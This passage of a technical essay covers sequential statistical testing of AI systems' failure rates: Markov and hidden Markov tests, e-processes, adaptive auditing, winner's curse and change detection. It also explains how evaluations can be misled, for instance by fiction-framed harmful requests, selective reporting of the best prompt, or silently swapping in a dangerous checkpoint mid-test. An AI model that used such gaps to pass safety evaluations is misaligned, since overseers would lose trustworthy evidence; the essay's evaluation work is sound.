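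### States the evaluator cannot see

The two-state chain assumes that the next result depends on the past only through the latest result. But bursts often have a cause the evaluator can't see, such as a server setting or an earlier turn in the conversation. A hidden Markov model covers such cases by assuming that an unseen state follows a Markov chain and that the probability of each result depends on the current state.

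Suppose a system alternates between a strict mode, in which it never fails, and a lax mode, in which it fails half the time. A lax spell lasts ten tests on average. A dangerous system is in the lax mode 10% of the time and an acceptable one 2% of the time, so their failure rates are still 5% and 1%.

To calculate the likelihood, the evaluator keeps one weight for each mode under each hypothesis. Before each test, she moves weight between the modes according to the chances of switching. After the test, she multiplies each weight by the chance of the observed result in that mode. The sum of the weights under a hypothesis is the probability of all the results so far under that hypothesis. Grossi and Lops (2008) apply a hidden Markov SPRT to radar in *Sequential detection of Markov targets with trajectory estimation*. They note that the computation grows in proportion to the number of observations,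 even though the number of possible paths through the hidden states grows exponentially.

With this likelihood, clearance takes 349 straight passes. An evaluator who doesn't know about the two modes might measure the lag-one correlation, find about 0.42 for dangerous systems and 0.44 for acceptable ones, and fit two-state chains to those figures. She would clear the system after 123 straight passes, and a dangerous system has a 27% chance of passing that many in a row. Her value of ρ is correct, but she assumes that the correlation falls by more than half with each further test, when it falls by only about a ninth.

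Fuh developed a general theory of the SPRT for hidden Markov models. The log-likelihood ratio in these models is hard to analyze as a sum of one term per observation, because every term involves all the possible hidden paths. Fuh instead wrote each likelihood as the norm of a product of random matrices, one for each observation. The logarithm of this norm can be written as a sum, which let him prove a version of Wald's formula with a correction for the starting and final states.

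Fuh used this formula to prove that the expected length of the SPRT exceeds the smallest possible expected length by an amount that stays bounded as both thresholds move outwards. This is stronger than Lai's general theorem, which guarantees only that the ratio of the two lengths approaches 1. Fuh's result requires a finite number of hidden states and a chain that keeps returning to all of them. It doesn't give the size of the bound, and at error rates of 5% even a few dozen extra tests would matter.

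The SPRT is unlikely to be exactly optimal for a chain, because its thresholds ignore the current state. A test after a pass can be much more informative than a test in the middle of a burst of failures, so two evaluators with the same likelihood ratio can face different prospects if one has just seen a pass and the other a failure. The best time to stop may therefore depend on the latest result. *Bayes Solution of Sequential Decision Problem for Markov Dependent Observations* (Bhat, 1964) allows for this by deriving an integral equation for the smallest achievable expected cost and applying it to Markov data.

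### Chains with unknown probabilities

So far the evaluator has known both chains. Fields, Javidi and Shekhar (2025), in *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains*, assume that she knows only the one under the null hypothesis. Their test works as follows:

1. Estimate the unknown chain from the results so far.
2. Run the next test. Multiply the evidence by the estimated chance of its result and divide by the chance under the null chain.
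3. Reject the null hypothesis if the evidence reaches 1/α. Otherwise go back to step 1.

If the null hypothesis is true, the evidence is a martingale, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever rejecting is at most α. This holds for any estimator that uses only earlier results and produces valid probabilities, though a bad estimator makes the test slow.

Fields and colleagues show that, with a good estimator, not knowing the alternative reduces the evidence by at most a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Suppose the null hypothesis is an acceptable system with ρ at 0.5, and the system is in fact dangerous with the same ρ. If the evidence grows at its average rate, an evaluator who knows the dangerous chain needs about 154 tests to reject the null with α at 5%. For an evaluator who has to estimate the chain, the bound raises this to about 360. Their bound on the expected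 number of tests also requires a limit on how many times more likely any transition is under the true chain than under the null, but in the running example that ratio never exceeds 5.

This test rejects the null hypothesis for any departure from the known chain, even if the failure rate is still exactly 1% and only the correlation differs. It also never accepts the null, so an evaluator can't use it to clear a system. Making the dangerous chain the null hypothesis doesn't solve this, because the test would also reject "exactly 5%" for a system that fails 20% of the time.

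Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, allow a whole set of chains under each hypothesis. They measure how hard it is to tell a true chain Q from a null chain P by the stationary-weighted divergence. For each state *i*, it takes the average log-likelihood ratio of the next result under Q, and it weights the states by π(i), the share of time that Q spends in each:

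D(Q, P) = Σᵢ π(i) Σⱼ Q(i, j) log[Q(i, j)/P(i, j)]

Let Q be the dangerous chain with ρ at 0.5 and P the acceptable one. If the system is dangerous, the next test adds an average of 0.0204 to the log-likelihood ratio after a pass, but only 0.0008 after a failure. A dangerous system passes 95% of its tests, so the weighted average is 0.95 × 0.0204 + 0.05 × 0.0008, or about 0.0195 per test. With independent results, the average is 0.0413.

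Sethi and colleagues then consider any test that rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α and is certain to reject a false one eventually. If the true chain is Q, they prove that

expected number of tests ≥ log(1/α)/D − constant

Here D is the divergence from Q to the nearest chain in the null set, and the constant depends on Q but not on α. At α = 5%, the leading term is about 73 tests when ρ = 0 and 154 when ρ = 0.5.

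The authors also have a two-sided version for an evaluator who wants to be able to clear systems as well as condemn them. For error rates of 5% and 5%, its leading term at ρ = 0 is the length that Wald's formula gives without overshoot:

| ρ | Straight passes to clear | One-sided test, dangerous system | Two-sided test, dangerous system | Two-sided test, acceptable system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
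| 0 | 72 | 73 | 64 | 107 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 95 | 84 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 144 | 154 | 136 | 220 |
| 0.8 | 362 | 388 | 343 | 556 |

The leading terms are a good guide to how the length grows with ρ, but the bound itself can be uninformative. At ρ = 0.5 the constant is about 900, so the bound is 154 minus 900, which is negative. A sharper form of the theorem, for a single null chain, replaces the constant with the correction for the first and last states, which is at most about two tests here.

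Sethi and colleagues also construct a test whose expected length matches the leading term as α tends to zero. In their simulation of a sampling algorithm with five states, 100 runs at α = 5% produced no false rejections, and they suggest that the threshold may be conservative. In the running example, suppose the null hypothesis includes every two-state chain with a failure rate of 1%, whatever its correlation. The nearest such chain to a dangerous system with ρ = 0.5 has a correlation of about 0.38, and not knowing ρ raises the leading term only from 154 to 172 tests. But the threshold in their test also rises with the number of visits to each state, and at the average rate of growth the evidence would need nearly 900 tests to reach it. The test's expected length gets close to the leading term only at error rates far smaller than 5%.

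### Whether AI test results form a known chain

None of the AI evaluation methods described so far uses an SPRT with a Markov likelihood. Miller's clustered errors, Wang's episodes and the UK AI Security Institute's hierarchical models all group related results but do not model the order in which results arrive. The Markov tests come from other fields. Grossi and Lops worked on radar, Fields and colleagues had network monitoring in mind, and Sethi and colleagues applied their test to sampling algorithms and to the models of decision-making used in reinforcement learning. An evaluator who borrows these tests has to check their assumptions herself.

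The chain has to be ergodic, meaning it can reach every state from every other and the influence of its starting state eventually fades. An AI agent with a persistent memory might violate this if one early refusal made it refuse for good. The extreme case is ρ = 1, where the first result repeats forever. A dangerous system then has a 95% chance of passing every test. An evaluator who knows that the results repeat learns nothing from passes after the first, so she never clears the system and her test never ends. Grossi and Lops list ergodicity among the conditions under which they prove that their test ends.

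Most of the theory also assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed. *Generalizations of Wald's fundamental identity* relaxes this assumption, but only for transition matrices that share an eigenvector once the scores are included. There is no reason to expect the matrices before and after an ordinary software update to meet this condition.

A two-state chain has short memory, so it treats a burst of failures that has lasted twenty tests as no more or less likely to continue than one that has just begun. This assumption fails if, for example, the burst comes from an outage that always lasts fifty tests. The evaluator can let the state include the last several results, but including five already takes 32 states, most of which will hardly ever occur when the failure rate is 1%. *Markov sequential pattern recognition* (2004) proposes a simpler correction for bursts that don't fit the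 chain, which adjusts the decision rule for the effective amount of independent information.

The most awkward assumption is that the evaluator knows ρ, because she cannot learn from a run of passes what happens after a failure. The probability of such a run depends almost entirely on p(1 − ρ), the chance that a pass is followed by a failure, and very different systems can share the same value. A dangerous system with p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.8 fails after 1% of its passes, and so does an acceptable system with p = 0.01 and independent results. No number of straight passes can distinguish the two, because the likelihood ratio in favour of the acceptable system rises to 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, after the first pass and stays there. The evaluator could separate them only after a failure, when the next test would fail with probability 81% for the dangerous system and 1% for the acceptable one.

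The evaluator needs failures to estimate ρ, but good systems seldom fail. An acceptable system takes 1,000 tests to produce ten failures on average. If the true chance of failing again is about a half, ten failures still leave a standard error of 16 percentage points on that chance. *Sequential tests for Markov dependence* describes a sequential likelihood-ratio test for whether a sequence has Markov dependence at all, but any such test also has too little data when failures are this rare. Underestimating ρ can lead her to clear a system too early. If she assumes 0.2 and the true value is 0.5, she clears the system after 90 straight passes, which a dangerous system has a 10% chance of producing.

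She could estimate ρ on a different set of tests where failures are common, but that assumes the correlation carries over. Removing the dependence is often better. If it comes from carry-over within a conversation, starting a new conversation for each test should eliminate it. If she can't restart the system, she can score only every fifth result. With ρ at 0.5, consecutive scored results then have a correlation of about 0.03, but the earliest possible clearance takes about 360 tests.

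### Tests for the worst case

An evaluator who can't estimate ρ may still be able to bound it. Minimax tests suit this situation because they minimise the worst result over a set of possible distributions. In *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes*, Fauß, Poor and Zoubir (2018) specify a set of possible distributions for the next observation in each state of the chain. They look for the test with the shortest worst-case expected length among those that keep the worst-case error rates within given limits. They include length because a test could otherwise avoid errors by postponing its decision indefinitely.

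The solution pairs a test with the distributions that are hardest for it, called least favourable. These are the members of the sets that most resemble one another, under a measure of similarity that the testing problem determines. In many tests with a fixed sample size, the least favourable distributions can be worked out in advance, but in a sequential test they depend on the data so far. The process that makes the test run longest keeps the total away from both thresholds by pushing it down when it nears the upper one and up when it nears the lower one. The least favourable process is a Markov process even if the observations are independent in the original model.

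This dependence on the data makes the problem easier in one respect. According to *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021), least favourable distributions for more than two hypotheses are almost impossible to find in tests with a fixed sample size. A sequential test breaks the problem into a series of decisions about one observation each, and least favourable distributions are well defined for each decision.

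Fauß and colleagues find the test iteratively. They start with some permitted distributions and compute the best test for them. Then they replace these with the permitted distributions that are most similar according to that test, and repeat until the results stop changing much. They don't prove that this always converges, and the computation becomes hard when the state has many dimensions.

A simpler test for the running example gives up the exact optimum but keeps the guarantee on errors. Suppose the evaluator knows only that ρ lies between 0 and 0.5. After a pass, a dangerous system then fails with a probability between 2.5% and 5%, and an acceptable one with a probability between 0.5% and 1%. The two closest values are 2.5% and 1%. After a failure, the two ranges overlap almost completely. So she scores the tests as follows:

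- After a pass, she multiplies the evidence of danger by 2.5 for a failure and by 0.975/0.99 for another pass.
- After a failure, she ignores the next result, whatever it is.

The first test keeps its usual multipliers. If the system is dangerous, the evidence for safety never grows on average for any ρ in the range, even if ρ changes from test to test. If the system is acceptable, the same is true of the evidence for danger. Each error rate is therefore at most 1/19 by Ville's inequality. Clearance takes 192 straight passes, compared with 144 for an evaluator who knows that ρ is 0.5.

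The method stops working when the range of ρ is too wide. Fauß and colleagues show that no test can meet the error limits unless the sets of distributions are far enough apart. If ρ could be as high as 0.8, a dangerous system and an acceptable one might both fail after only 1% of their passes. The ranges of failure rates after a failure overlap too, so a process could satisfy both hypotheses at every step except the first. The evaluator can clear a system on such evidence only if she has some other reason to rule out correlations that high.

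## Tests chosen in the light of earlier results

Evaluators often deliberately make later tests depend on earlier results. An evaluator may use the results to decide when to stop, which case to test next, or what to report. For instance, she may send more requests of the kind that has just produced a failure, or try twenty system prompts and publish the score of the best one. Wald's test allows her to stop whenever she chooses. A generalisation of it also allows her to choose cases freely, but the conclusion then covers less than many evaluators would like. If she uses the results to choose what to report, she needs a higher threshold or fresh data.

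### Repeated looks at a p-value

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the system is dangerous and fails on 5% of requests. After 59 tests with no failures, the p-value is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An evaluator who had planned exactly 59 tests could then clear the system and keep her false-clearance rate under 5%.

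Now suppose she has no plan, checks the p-value after every test and stops as soon as it falls to 5%. If one of the first 59 tests fails, she simply carries on. At test 93 a single failure is few enough for clearance, at test 124 two failures are, and so on:

| Tests so far | Failures allowed | Chance that she has cleared a dangerous system by now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
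| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

Each row would be a valid test if it were the only one. Using them together more than doubles the error rate by test 181, and the rate keeps rising. Each time the sample grows a hundredfold, 99% of the results are new, so the p-value is almost a fresh draw with about a 5% chance of falling below 5%. An evaluator who never stops looking gets infinitely many such draws, so she is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee in the same way, according to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026).

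### Betting against the null hypothesis

The remedy starts from a null hypothesis about each step. The conditional null states that at every test *t*, given everything seen so far, the chance of failure is at most *p*:

P(test t fails | past) ≤ p

Suppose *p* is 1%. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on failures at odds that would be fair if each test failed with probability exactly 1%. Before each test, she stakes a fraction *s* of her wealth. A failure returns 100 times the stake and a pass loses it, so her wealth is multiplied by 1 + 99*s* after a failure and 1 − *s* after a pass. She may use anything she has seen to choose the next case and stake, as long as she chooses both before seeing the result.

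If the next test fails with probability pₜ given the past, the expected multiplier is

(1 − pₜ)(1 − s) + pₜ(1 + 99s) = 1 − s + 100spₜ

This is at most 1 whenever pₜ is at most 1%, so under the conditional null her expected wealth never grows. Ville's inequality applies to her wealth as it does to a likelihood ratio, so the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

The bettor's wealth is an e-process, a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Wald's test is a special case, in which the multipliers of 5 and 0.96 result from staking 4/99 of her wealth, or about 4%, on every test.

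Here are six tests by an evaluator who changes both the cases and the stakes as she goes:

| Test | Case | Stake | Result | Multiplier | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Plain harmful request | 4% | Pass | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Plain request, new topic | 4% | Pass | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Request framed as fiction | 4% | Failure | 4.96 | 4.57 |
| 4 | Fiction, new topic | 20% | Pass | 0.80 | 3.66 |
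| 5 | Fiction, longer story | 10% | Pass | 0.90 | 3.29 |
| 6 | Longer story, new topic | 10% | Failure | 10.90 | 35.9 |

Her wealth is now above 20, so she rejects the hypothesis that every case had at most a 1% chance of failure. After the third test she followed up a suspicion and raised her stake, but neither choice affects the guarantee.

Betting also shows what was wrong with the repeated p-values. An evaluator who stakes all her wealth against the dangerous hypothesis on every test can clear a system after 59 straight passes, but a single failure leaves her with nothing. To survive a failure she has to hold some wealth back, which slows its growth. With Wald's stakes and a threshold of 20, she needs 73 straight passes. The evaluator with the p-value gave herself another chance at 93 tests if one failed, but still required only 59 straight passes to stop early.

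### What the conclusion covers

The calculation behind this guarantee covers only the next step and is conditional on everything that came before, so it doesn't matter how the evaluator picked the next case. She could use a formula, a hunch or another model's advice.

However, the bound on the chance of failure must hold after every possible past. In the Markov chain with a long-run failure rate of 1% and ρ at 0.5, the system fails 50.5% of the time after a failure. The conditional null with *p* at 1% is then false, and an e-process may well reject it even though the average failure rate is acceptable. The method protects against the evaluator's own choices, but it does not remove carry-over from one result to the next.

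When an evaluator is free to choose cases, the meaning of her verdict also depends on which ones she chooses. If a system fails half the time on 2% of requests and never on the rest, its average failure rate is 1%. An evaluator who finds the weak spot, tests only there and uses Wald's stakes has a 94% chance of condemning the system within seven tests. Her verdict is correct for the cases she tested, but it would be a false alarm if she presented it as a verdict on average use. The opposite mistake, clearing a system that fails too often, is more dangerous. If another system fails half the time on 10% of requests and never on the rest, its average failure rate is 5%, but an evaluator who never tests that 10% will clear it after 73 tests.

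If she keeps her stake constant, she can at least draw a conclusion about the average failure chance of the cases she tested. Her wealth divided by the product of the expected multipliers so far is a martingale. When she bets on passes against a failure rate of 5%, the expected multipliers average at most 1 whenever the average failure chance is at least 5%. Positive numbers that average at most 1 have a product of at most 1, so her wealth is then no larger than the martingale. The probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 while the average failure chance is at least 5% is therefore at most 5%.

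This argument fails if the stakes vary, because the tester could bet heavily on cases she knows to be easy. Rejection then shows only that at least one tested case had a chance of failure below 5%.

To learn about average use, a tester has to choose cases at random with probabilities she knows. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, distinguishes the mix of cases the tester wants to learn about from the mix she samples, and weights each result by the case's share of the first mix divided by its share of the second. Hait compares pairs of systems, but the same weights work for one system's failure rate. Suppose a tenth of requests look suspicious and she spends half of her tests on them. A failure there counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of a failure, and a failure among the other requests counts as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the system fails on half of the suspicious requests and none of the others,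 25% of her tests fail, and the weighted average is 25% × 0.2 = 5%, which is the true failure rate in average use.

The weights limit how much she can bet, because a single failure among the ordinary requests now counts as 1.8 and her wealth has to stay nonnegative if it happens. Even at the largest stake this allows, clearance takes 107 straight passes instead of 59. An evaluator who searches by intuition has no sampling probabilities to put into the weights, so she can't recover the average.

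### The model's null and the auditor's null

Someone who searches for weak spots may not care about the average. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the question in terms of failure modes. A failure mode is a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of inputs and on which the system's average score falls below a target *q*. They test two null hypotheses:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists: every subgroup with a share of at least ε has an average score of at least *q*.
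- The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will succeed: by test *m* at the latest it will reach subgroups that score below *q*, and it will select only such subgroups from then on.

Rejecting the model's null means the auditor has found a failure mode, and rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed this particular audit. The two nulls can't both be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level and still have at most a 5% chance of any false rejection.

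In each round, the auditor names a subgroup, draws a case from it at random and scores the answer. If the null hypothesis for the model is true, the chance of failure is at most 1 − q whichever subgroup the auditor names, so bets on failure form an e-process. The simplest version bets on one fixed failure rate. A more flexible version estimates the rate from earlier results before each bet. A third also spreads the bets over possible starting times, in case the auditor is slow to find a weak subgroup.

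Zhou and colleagues assume that scores are independent and identically distributed given the query. This assumption fails if earlier queries affect the system's later answers, through a conversation or an agent's memory, or if the grader becomes stricter during the audit.

The random draw also matters, because a subgroup with 90% accuracy may contain one question that the system always gets wrong, and an auditor who picks that question by hand can reject the model's null hypothesis when it is true. If the auditor writes the cases herself, Zhou and colleagues accept that the conclusion applies to her way of writing them. Any weak spot she finds may be rarer in real use than ε, and a clean audit doesn't rule out weak spots in real use.

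The auditor's null is harder to test because it is a claim about what the search will eventually find. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject it before the budget of *m* cases is spent. They compare two possible futures. In one, the auditor never settles on a failing subgroup, so the null is false. In the other, the auditor selects exactly the same subgroups up to test *m* − 1 and then only failing ones, so the null is true. The results before test *m* have the same distribution in both futures. A test at the 5% level rejects a true null at most 5% of the time, so before test *m* it can reject the false one no more often than that. A sound system therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing early, which a test that ignored the data could match.

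The auditor therefore starts betting against the null at test *m*. With a target accuracy of 85% and *m* = 40, even an auditor who stakes everything on correct answers needs 19 correct answers in a row, so the system can't pass before test 58.

A pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor is good enough at finding failures. Zhou and colleagues call a search strategy asymptotically consistent if the scores of the subgroups it selects eventually settle below *q* whenever a failure mode exists. For such a strategy, the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as *m* grows without limit. At any finite *m*, a system can also pass because the search was poor.

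### Two experiments with adaptive auditors

Zhou and colleagues first simulated failure modes on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They set the right and wrong answers so that accuracy was at least 85% in biology and physics. In chemistry, accuracy ranged from 25–40% for a large failure mode to 60–77% for a small one, and was 92–96% when there was none. The target accuracy was 85%, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. The adaptive auditor had no subject labels. It trained small neural networks on the questions it had already scored and used them to choose the next one. In a second version of the experiment, a language model wrote the questions.

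Of the methods that used this auditor, the one that estimated the failure rate and spread its bets over starting times detected the most failure modes. Auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance did much worse and often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct but easy to mistake for proof of robustness. An auditor given the weak spot in advance could finish in 15 to 25 questions.

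In 100 runs where the simulated system had no failure mode, no method reported one. This was a fairly easy check on false alarms, because every question had at least the target chance of a correct answer, so the conditional null held however the questions were chosen. An auditor that seeks out the hardest questions might raise a false alarm on a subgroup with an acceptable average but a few very hard questions, and the runs did not include such a subgroup.

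The second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted information on topics such as housing and substance use from 81 clinical notes. Human experts had annotated each note in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Zhou and colleagues set the target at 83%, and 11 categories fell below it. In 40 simulated audits of up to 400 comparisons each, the adaptive auditor came to choose the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it. The same betting method again detected failure modes most often, and only an auditor given some of the weak categories in advance needed fewer comparisons.

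How soon an audit ends depends heavily on how bad the failure mode is. Zhou and colleagues required a failure mode to cover at least 5% of inputs, so it had to span at least two of the 28 equally large categories. An auditor who tested only the two worst categories, with 58% and 68% agreement, would need about 26 comparisons if her wealth grew at the best possible average rate. For two categories with 77% and 79% agreement, she would need about 360, but the two contain only 162. The experiment's 2,268 comparisons also come from only 81 notes, so it provides less evidence about future patients than the number of comparisons might suggest.

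### Saving labels on a fixed benchmark

Other researchers choose cases adaptively to estimate a benchmark average with fewer labels. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for a large fixed pool of questions:

1. Before the evaluation starts, use a cheap surrogate to estimate the model's loss on every question.
2. Draw the next question at random, giving higher probabilities to questions on which the surrogate is more likely to be wrong. Each remaining question keeps at least 40% of the probability it would have under uniform sampling.
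3. Get the true label, divide the surrogate's error by the probability of having drawn that question, and use the result to correct the estimate for the whole pool.
4. Run an e-process against every possible value of the average, and keep the values whose e-process is still below the rejection threshold. These form the confidence interval.
5. Stop when the interval is narrow enough.

The division in step 3 keeps the estimate unbiased because each question contributes its own share of the pool's total error, on average over all possible draws. For example, in a pool of 100 questions, an error of 1 on a question drawn with probability 4% adds 1/(100 × 0.04), or 25 percentage points, to that round's estimate.

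The experiments compared the number of labels needed for an interval 5 percentage points wide. The baseline was a standard e-process with uniform sampling, and the middle column used the new estimator with uniform sampling and no surrogate:

| Benchmark | Baseline | New estimator alone | Full method | Total saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
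| AG News | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

Most of the saving therefore came without choosing questions adaptively. The surrogate and the adaptive sampling together saved 18% to 37% of the remaining labels. The method saves only labels, because it needs the tested model's answers to the whole pool before it starts. It is most useful when grading is expensive and running the model is cheap.

The same work shows how an adaptive method can lose its guarantee. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, uses the same labels to divide the pool into groups and to calculate its intervals. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

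An interval 5 points wide is too coarse for the running example, where the two failure rates are only 4 points apart. To generalise from the pool to new questions, the method widens the interval by an amount that depends only on the pool's size. With 1,000 questions, this adds 4.7 points on each side. Even a total width of 5 points requires a pool of more than 3,500 questions.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results on a benchmark to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. They choose each question so that the evidence against the two ends of the current confidence interval grows as fast as possible. They also tried mixing this rule with uniform sampling and with choosing questions to improve the predictions.

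In their experiments on synthetic data, no rule saved the most queries in every setting, and uniform sampling was often competitive. This is partly due to the limit on stakes described above, which raised the number of passes from 59 to 107. If a rule gives some questions a very small probability of being chosen, the bettor has to stake little on every question in case one of those comes up. The predictions were also less useful when the new model differed from the earlier ones, as a new frontier model might.

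*Knowing When to Stop* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's software made larger savings, cutting 57% to 97% of planned trials across nine validation settings while reaching the same overall conclusions as the full run. But the baseline is a fixed plan that tests each of 200 items ten times, which may be far more than an evaluation needs. The software stops when its Bayesian estimates are precise or stable enough, so it doesn't have the guarantee of an e-process.

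### Reporting the best of many results

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 system prompts to make a model safe, but the model fails on 5% of requests with each one. She runs Wald's test on each prompt with fresh cases. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing its prompt, so the chance that at least one prompt passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same thing happens if she computes 20 unrelated safety metrics and reports the most favourable.

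If she keeps a separate e-process for each prompt, she can correct for this by raising the threshold from 20 to 400. Each ineffective prompt then has at most a 1 in 400 chance of being cleared, so the chance of clearing any ineffective prompt among the 20 is at most 5%. Clearing a prompt takes 146 straight passes instead of 73. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) likewise builds a separate e-process for each candidate configuration of a model.

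An e-process doesn't help a tester who chooses a prompt for its good results and then counts those same results as evidence. The conditional null covers only results she hadn't seen when she chose the prompt. The chosen prompt probably did well partly by luck, so its score overstates its true performance on average, an effect known as the winner's curse. This can happen even when the tester is honest, though a developer with something to gain could exploit it deliberately.

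*The Winner’s Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured this bias for two small language models on three text classification tasks. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of test items, so halving it takes about four times as many items. On one of the tasks, with 100 prompts and 100 items, the winner's measured accuracy was 8.8 percentage points too high.

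Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that an evaluator should report how well the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying a model performs on new data. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has produced a final shortlist of prompts. It splits a separate set of questions in two, using one half to weight the prompts and the other to score the weighted mixture. It then averages over ten such splits and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the selection.

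A test of SIREN used 11 models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with two search methods and four search budgets. When the same questions were used to pick the winner and to score it, the winner's average score was between 1.0 and 3.1 points above the reference value. For random search on mathematics, that score correctly showed in only 21 of 44 cases whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, while SIREN did so in 42.

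Those figures exaggerate the effect of reusing questions, because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture. The mixture weights prompts nearly equally, so two prompts with accuracies of 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, and a good prompt's true performance is higher than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps include differences between reporting rules.

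One of their baselines gives a fairer comparison because it also picks a single winner, but scores it on held-out questions and averages over repeated splits. Its scores were 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference. The difference between the two ways of scoring a winner, which is mostly due to reuse, was only 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method. That could still decide a close comparison between two prompts.

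How to correct for the winner's curse depends on what the evaluator wants to know, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues for randomised experiments. Suppose the winning prompt scored 98%, its true pass rate is 95%, and the best prompt in the set has a true rate of 96%. The score overstates the chosen prompt's true rate by 3 points and the best prompt's by 2, and the evaluator lost 1 point by choosing the wrong prompt. An evaluator who has to approve one particular version needs to correct the 3-point error, and can do so by testing that version on fresh cases.

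Rankings of models have the same weakness. *The Leaderboard Lottery* used data calibrated to a public leaderboard and varied the prompts at random. The top-ranked model was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The proposed remedy is to report a set of models that probably includes the best one. On many benchmarks, that set contains more than one model.

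## Models and tests that change over time

An evaluator who picks her own tests knows what she picked, but she may not know that the developer has updated the model or that its users have started asking for different things. If either happens during a sequential test, which can run for weeks, the test's total combines results from before and after the change.

In the running example, a failure rate of 1% can become one of 5% in three quite different ways:

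- The system changes. A new checkpoint, a silent update or a new set of tools makes the model fail more often.
- The instrument changes. If the old grader recognised only one failure in five, a system that fails on 5% of requests scored 1%, and it scores 5% as soon as the evaluator gets a better grader. Revised tasks and better elicitation (prompts and tools that bring out what a model can do) can shift scores in the same way.
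- The conditions of use change. Suppose the model fails on half of all requests of one kind and on no others. If that kind grows from 2% to 10% of use, the failure rate in use rises from 1% to 5%, while a fixed test suite keeps showing 1%.

The evaluator has to know whether the model, the grader or the way the model is used has changed. If there is a new checkpoint, her old results are evidence about a different model. If the grader has changed, she can regrade her saved answers, and if the use has changed, she can reweight her old results.

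### How old passes hide a new failure rate

Suppose an acceptable checkpoint passes its first 60 tests and the developer then replaces it with one that fails on 5% of requests. Wald's total stands at −2.47, so the new checkpoint needs only 12 more straight passes for clearance. It has a 54% chance of managing that (0.95¹²). In a fresh test it would need 72, and its chance would be 2.5%. Including the routes with some failures, its total chance of clearance is 61% instead of 5%:

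| Passes before the swap | Further straight passes needed | Chance of a clean run | Total chance of clearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20 | 52 | 6.9% | 12% |
| 40 | 32 | 19% | 27% |
| 60 | 12 | 54% | 61% |
| 70 | 2 | 90% | 92% |

An e-process doesn't prevent this. With constant stakes, it supports a conclusion about the average failure chance across the tests that the evaluator ran. If 60 tests had a 1% failure chance and 12 had a 5% chance, the average is 1.7%. She could then correctly conclude that the average is below 5%, even though the model she is about to approve has a 5% failure chance.

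Those last 12 passes barely distinguish an acceptable checkpoint from a dangerous one under any formula, because an acceptable checkpoint produces 12 straight passes 89% of the time and a dangerous one 54% of the time. An evaluator who knows when the swap happened can start again from zero, but otherwise the possibility of a swap limits what any clean run can show. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance before each test that the developer silently replaces an acceptable checkpoint with a dangerous one. Starting from even odds, unbroken passes can never raise the odds that the current checkpoint is acceptable above about 41 to 1. If the chance is 1 in 200, the limit is about 7 to 1, well short of the 19 to 1 that clearance requires.

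### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Change-point detection looks for the moment at which the distribution of results changes. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It uses Wald's scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score of the latest result)

After 60 passes, the CUSUM total is 0, while the total in Wald's test is −2.47. A failure still adds 1.609 and a pass still subtracts 0.0412. If the evaluator sets the alarm at a likelihood ratio of 20 (2.996 in logarithms), two failures with at most five passes between them trigger the CUSUM alarm, however many passes came before. In Wald's test, two failures straight after the 60 passes would bring the total to only 0.74.

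Adding up the possible paths gives the average number of tests from a total of zero until the alarm:

| Failure rate | Average tests until the alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,130 |
| 2% | 281 |
| 3% | 137 |
| 5% | 63 |
| 10% | 26 |

For an acceptable system, any alarm is false, so the 1,130 in the top row is the average time to a false alarm. The other rows show how long a change goes undetected. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a rather different detector, whose expected delay also varies inversely with how much the change raises the average loss.

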